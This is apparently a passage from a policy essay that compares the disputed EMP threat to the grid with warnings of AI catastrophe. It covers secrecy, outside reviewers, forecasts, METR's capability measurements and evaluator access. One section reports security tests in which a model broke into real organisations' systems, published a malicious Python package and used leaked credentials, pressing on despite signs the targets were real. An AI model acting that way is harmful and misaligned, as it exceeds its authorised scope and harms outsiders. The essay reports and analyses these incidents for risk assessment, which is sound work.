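Some of this information would help an attacker. If an enemy knew how strong a field American forces could withstand, its weapon designers would know what field strength to exceed. A list of the voltages at which particular relays fail would help them choose a weapon and a burst height. The names of nine critical substations would help saboteurs armed only with rifles, like those who damaged the Metcalf substation in California.

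Roscoe Bartlett told the 2008 hearing that people had advised him not to talk about EMP because it might give adversaries ideas. Graham replied that adversaries "knew about it before the commission was ever established". He said the Commission had begun by reviewing foreign publications on the subject to decide how much it could safely say.

Pry's collection of foreign articles supports Graham on the general principle. One article from 2000 estimated that a one-kiloton warhead exploded 40 kilometres above Taiwan would damage unprotected computers and radar within 100 kilometres. But an Indian academic writing in 1999 took his figures from an American study of the late 1980s. Foreign experts had learned some of what they knew from American publications, so officials had reason to be careful about publishing more.

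Graham's reply is therefore a good argument for discussing how EMP works and how strong a pulse civilian equipment might face, but not for publishing the failure voltage of every relay, which foreign writers could not have known. In 2017 he went further and accused the Defense Department of withholding data on the pulse and its effects that adversaries already had. He may have been right, but outsiders could not check, because they would have needed to know both what the department had and what foreign governments had learned.

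Secrecy was only one reason for the lack of data. Graham also wrote that in 1996 the department could have bought the complete Russian archive on the effects of nuclear weapons at a modest price, but did not. Those records might have answered some of the questions about the 1962 Soviet tests that people were still debating twenty years later.

### Did openness change anyone's mind?

Publishing the data changed some of the calculations but had little visible effect on anyone's position. In 2022 EPRI used the newly public data and reached a lower transformer count than before. This should have mattered to people who had called the pulse in its earlier work too weak, but the main campaigners did not change their position, and EPRI had no reason to change its own.

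In August 2021, seven months after Brouillette's memorandum, Radasky and Pry (2021) wrote a report for the private EMP Task Force that still had chapters titled "Any Nuke Will Do" and "Nationwide Blackout". They were not necessarily ignoring the new benchmarks, since Brouillette had stated that his waveforms did not specify how much risk the infrastructure faced. The waveforms described only field strength, while the two sides disagreed mainly about how much equipment would break and how quickly crews could repair it.

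People could also quote a published document selectively. In 2011 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government and often works on classified problems, studied what solar storms could do to the grid. The EMP Commission's 2017 executive report quoted JASON's finding that "no one is in charge" of the federal response and described it as a finding about EMP. That is defensible because the Commission counted solar storms as natural EMP. But the passages of the executive report that High Frontier reprinted leave out JASON's doubts about the worst case. Anyone could find the omission because the JASON study was public.

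### Outside reviewers with clearances

Governments can let independent experts see secret evidence and publish their conclusions. JASON's *Impacts of Severe Space Weather on the Electric Grid* (2011) shows how useful this can be. DHS had asked the group whether John Kappenman's worst case for a solar storm, in which millions of people lose power for months or years, was plausible. Kappenman briefed the scientists and answered their questions, and they also consulted engineers from Finland and Quebec who had dealt with solar storms.

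The worst case did not convince the scientists, who objected that it rested on "proprietary algorithms" unsuitable for deciding national policy. They still thought severe damage was possible and recommended protecting transformers soon. They also proposed a thorough review of Kappenman's work that would compare his methods with those used in other countries, in a forum that could keep his methods confidential. The same arrangement could work for classified models of nuclear EMP.

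DHS then briefly withheld the study, whose findings made the danger look smaller. Aftergood (2011), in *JASON on Severe Space Weather and the Electric Grid*, reports that the department refused to release any of it, citing a legal privilege for internal deliberations. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, obtained a copy anyway, and DHS released the report on 27 December 2011.

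In 2007 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, completed a study of terrorism and the power grid. They wrote it for public release, but DHS classified all of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012), the Academies asked which guidance justified the decision but did not receive it. They formally requested a new review in August 2010, and DHS approved publication two years later, withholding only several pages. If those pages were the only sensitive part, nearly all of the report could have been safely released five years earlier.

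In both cases the agency that paid for the advice also decided whether the public could read it. An independent panel would be more useful if the agency agreed to publication rules before the work began. Those rules could set a deadline for the security review, require written reasons for each cut, and let the panel appeal to someone outside the agency. Regular reviews of classification rules also help. By July 2012 DHS had cancelled 16 of its 74 classification guides and decided that 157 subtopics no longer needed protection.

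Such a panel would need some members from outside the small circle of EMP specialists, and the public would still have to trust its judgement. But it could settle some questions without publishing anything dangerous. For example, it could read the Commission's notes of its meeting with the two Russian generals, if the notes survive, and report whether the generals said that a warhead design had reached North Korea or only that engineers had gone there to work.

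## What does the EMP dispute suggest about judging warnings of AI catastrophe?

Some AI researchers, company leaders and writers warn that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Like the EMP campaigners, they warn of a catastrophe that has never happened, and critics accuse them of inflating the threat.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared the two dangers directly in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021). They asked whether an extra dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on preparing for a loss of electricity and industry or on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. EMP was one possible cause of the loss, along with solar storms, cyberattacks and pandemics. They thought hardening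 power grids might be too expensive to happen, and proposed spending about $30 million on a network of backup shortwave radios, tested instructions for farming and making tools without industry, and government plans for moving people to food and shelter.

They ran their model twice, once with inputs mostly from Denkenberger and a conference poll, and once with Sandberg's.

| Average input or result | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
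|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of the world's industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all of it | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if nearly all industry fails | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Confidence that the 30 millionth dollar does more good than a dollar for AGI safety | 88% | 50% |

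The 16 per cent is the average answer from an audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of spending money that do the most good. Half the respondents chose the top range, 10 to 100 per cent, and the researchers counted each of those answers as 30 per cent, which accounts for almost the whole average.

Both versions gave about 99 per cent confidence that the next dollar should go to preparing for a loss of industry, mainly because so few people had worked on it. The model assumes that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the money already spent, and by the researchers' count less than $100,000 had gone directly to this work. The next dollar was therefore worth at least 300 times as much as the 30 millionth, while the model valued AGI safety as if $3 billion had already gone to it. In a preprint, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions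 for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the same researchers wrote that AGI safety was more important overall and deserved more money in total.

Denkenberger and another of the four researchers worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops this kind of preparation and would be an obvious recipient of the money. Two of the four had also published on AGI safety. The four wrote that one or two nuclear weapons could disable an entire country. EPRI's 2019 results had already called that into question for a single weapon. Sandberg (2014) had been more careful in *Electromagnetic disaster could cost trillions and affect millions*, calling such a disaster a global catastrophic risk but not yet an existential one.

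Denkenberger and colleagues compared the dangers, not the public arguments about them. The parallels below between the two arguments are this report's own, and the writers cited should not be held responsible for them.

### Scenarios, probabilities and interests

The closest counterpart to *One Second After* is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional AI company whose systems take over programming and then research. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The detail in the scenario, like the detail in Forstchen's novel, can make the danger seem more likely.

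But "AI 2027" also contains dated, numerical predictions, which its authors have checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. A novel about Black Mountain can't be graded this way. The grades measure the speed of progress, though, not whether an advanced AI would turn on people.

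People who discuss AI catastrophe often give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of its probability. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe the probabilities of the various outcomes as highly uncertain. Estimates also depend on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Among researchers asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one form of the first and so cannot be more likely, which is the mistake the forecasters in Istanbul made about Poland.

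Like the 90 per cent death toll, a p(doom) is someone's judgement and does not rest on a tested model, although it estimates how likely a catastrophe is rather than how bad it would be. When the number comes from a survey, it is at least obvious that it is an opinion.

Interests are harder to sort out in the AI debate than in the EMP dispute, because an AI company can gain from either alarm or calm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks when they face awkward evidence or regulation, whereas the cigarette companies of the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Warnings about a product's power can also impress investors. But the same warnings may bring laws that the companies would rather avoid, so a company can also gain by playing the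 danger down.

Politicians have interests too. President Trump, whose government has to decide whether to regulate AI, called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. The word implies a certainty that the evidence doesn't support, as does a confident prediction of extinction.

### The case against alarm, and the replies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect it to spread slowly, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Their reasons are that organisations and laws change slowly and that people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also think a high test score is a poor guide to how well a system would do a real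 job.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. However clever a system is, it needs access to money, machinery or other people's computers to do great harm, and people can restrict and monitor that access. They have argued separately that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. Restricting AI because of such estimates could concentrate it in a few companies and leave society less able to cope with ordinary failures.

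An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It argues that existential risk is not the pressing problem "alarmists" believe it is, and that officials should spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI. But it also argues that protective measures will become necessary as systems approach human intelligence.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research may be an exception to slow adoption. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a new model, but the company that built it can use it the same day. If each model speeds up work on the next, AI could become far more capable before the rest of society has adjusted. People can measure whether this is happening.

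METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

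These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests, was not surprised by the results and wanted much more testing of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other fields.

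Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from inside two AI companies on the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave a length 33 times what OpenAI experienced in its own research and 41 times what Google did. The original "AI 2027" scenario gave lengths more than 110 times what either company experienced.

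A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it is less damaging to the forecasts than it sounds. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated level about a year and a half late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the trend is very similar at 50 and 80 per cent success, so the calculation is a reasonable rough guide. Naam's better evidence against the forecasts is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, Narayanan and Kapoor's account looks right even inside the companies that build AI.

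METR's other November study points the other way. It estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts, which it had already revised twice that year:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought forward the date by which Kokotajlo thought AI as likely as not to be able to replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
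- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier and admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses".
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

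The EMP campaigners seldom changed a published estimate in response to new data. The AI forecasters do revise theirs, which is to their credit but does not make the latest forecast accurate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they inferred from METR's estimate in November. The model was badly wrong, the estimate is too high, or both. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving, but they cannot learn from this whether people could control the result.

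### Failures that people can study

In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

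When Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. The September study withdrew this explanation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence piece by piece. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the system was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that its actions were reckless.

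Anthropic could restart its model from chosen points in the incident, whereas nobody can rerun Starfish Prime with one detail changed. It also searched about 481 million records for similar cases and built a replica of the test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The first explanation of the incident, which understated the problem, stood for less than two months, while the EMP campaigners were still citing Iranian military writings five years after a critic showed they had been misquoted.

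The incidents show that models can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, and that Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misconduct this severe. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The models had been told to hack something, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public products were off. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between models. The disaster in "AI 2027" would require an AI to pursue its own aims and defeat people's efforts to stop it. Predicting that outcome from these incidents is a long extrapolation, as was predicting a continent-wide catastrophe from a few blown fuses in Hawaii, though researchers can test some of the steps in the AI case.

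### Secret models and outside evaluators

Much of the evidence about AI is as closed to the public as the data on relays and warheads, but it is held mostly by companies. One of the four incidents involved an unreleased Anthropic research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot test such a model unless the company gives them access.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic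 said the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, as the Pentagon's reasons for secrecy often were, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage.

METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's conclusions depended on the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same right to disclose would have improved the EMP debate, in which readers of Graham's 2017 report saw only the words "deleted text" where material had been removed.

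The cuts still matter for everyone who relies on METR. Lifland and colleagues said METR's study was the biggest single reason they moved their forecast to 2027, so part of that forecast rests on evidence its readers cannot see.

Access also let METR check what Anthropic told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

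METR has also publicly contradicted its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. By contrast, when the EMP Commission disputed a classified intelligence report, the public could not read either side's reasoning.

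AI companies are changing the terms of access for outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. Its other evaluators had less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements go further than anything the EMP Commission's critics had, but both companies keep some control over what the public reads.

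### Why the EMP case cannot settle the AI one

Even if every number in the EMP campaign were inflated, an AI catastrophe would be no less likely, because the number of relays a pulse destroys is unrelated to how an AI system behaves. One inflated warning would count against another only if the same people, data or methods had produced both.

A sceptic might answer that most dramatic warnings turn out to be wrong, so any new one should be given less weight. Working out how much less would require a fair sample of past warnings, including the accurate ones. People usually choose examples that suit them, citing Iraq's missing weapons to justify doubt or Pearl Harbor, as both Huckabee and the EMP Commission did, to justify alarm. Even a fair average would only be a starting point, to be adjusted as evidence about AI came in.

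The EMP dispute is more useful for showing where errors enter an argument. Five checks follow from it, and each is applied below to one claim about AI.

The simplest way to check a warning is to trace a number in it to its source. For example, according to Bot Mutiny, the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed rests largely on a benchmark index that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, so "twice as fast" may mean different things on different benchmarks. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. Unlike the 90 per cent death toll in the EMP campaign, the claim of doubled speed is based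 on a measurement, but one much less exact than "doubled" suggests.

Possibility and likelihood also need separate arguments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) moves within a few paragraphs from METR's estimate to the view that AI improving itself this quickly would probably kill everyone, though he lists several ways the process might stop, including the companies deciding to stop it. METR's figures support the claim that rapid self-improvement is possible, but they don't address whether it would be fatal, which depends on whether developers could control the resulting systems. EMP campaigners made a similar leap when they defended a death toll by pointing out that Starfish Prime was real.

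A third check is to ask what evidence would lower the estimate. Radasky and Pry treated even a weak North Korean test as a sign of an advanced weapon, so little could have reassured them. The forecast that AI will be able to replace the best researchers in 2027 is easier to test because it has a date. It would already look doubtful if Anthropic's pace fell back to its old rate, or if models still could not design a useful test by next summer. The claim that such an AI would then escape control is harder to check in advance, and the people who make it should name the experimental results that would reassure them. Sceptics should also say what would change their minds. The case for treating AI as a normal technology would be weaker if models began to choose and complete open-ended research projects without human direction.

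The interests of both sides need checking. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* wondered whether the July disclosure was partly marketing, since a model that can break into companies sounds impressive. Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that the summer's hacking incidents at AI companies were security failures, and that talk of rogue models shifts blame from a company to its product. They have a point about responsibility, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But neither motive changes what happened, and readers do not have to take the word of the company or its critics, because Anthropic published the record of the worst case and gave METR eight weeks, with an option for more, to investigate all four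 incidents.

The last check is to judge a measure separately from its advocates, as with the transformer devices in Maine. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down. An industry-wide pause would delay any benefits of the next models, and rivals in several countries would have to agree to it, so its value depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Letting outside evaluators into the companies has far smaller drawbacks. People who think the 2027 forecast is absurd have as much reason to support outside evaluation as people who believe it, because the evaluators might prove either side right.
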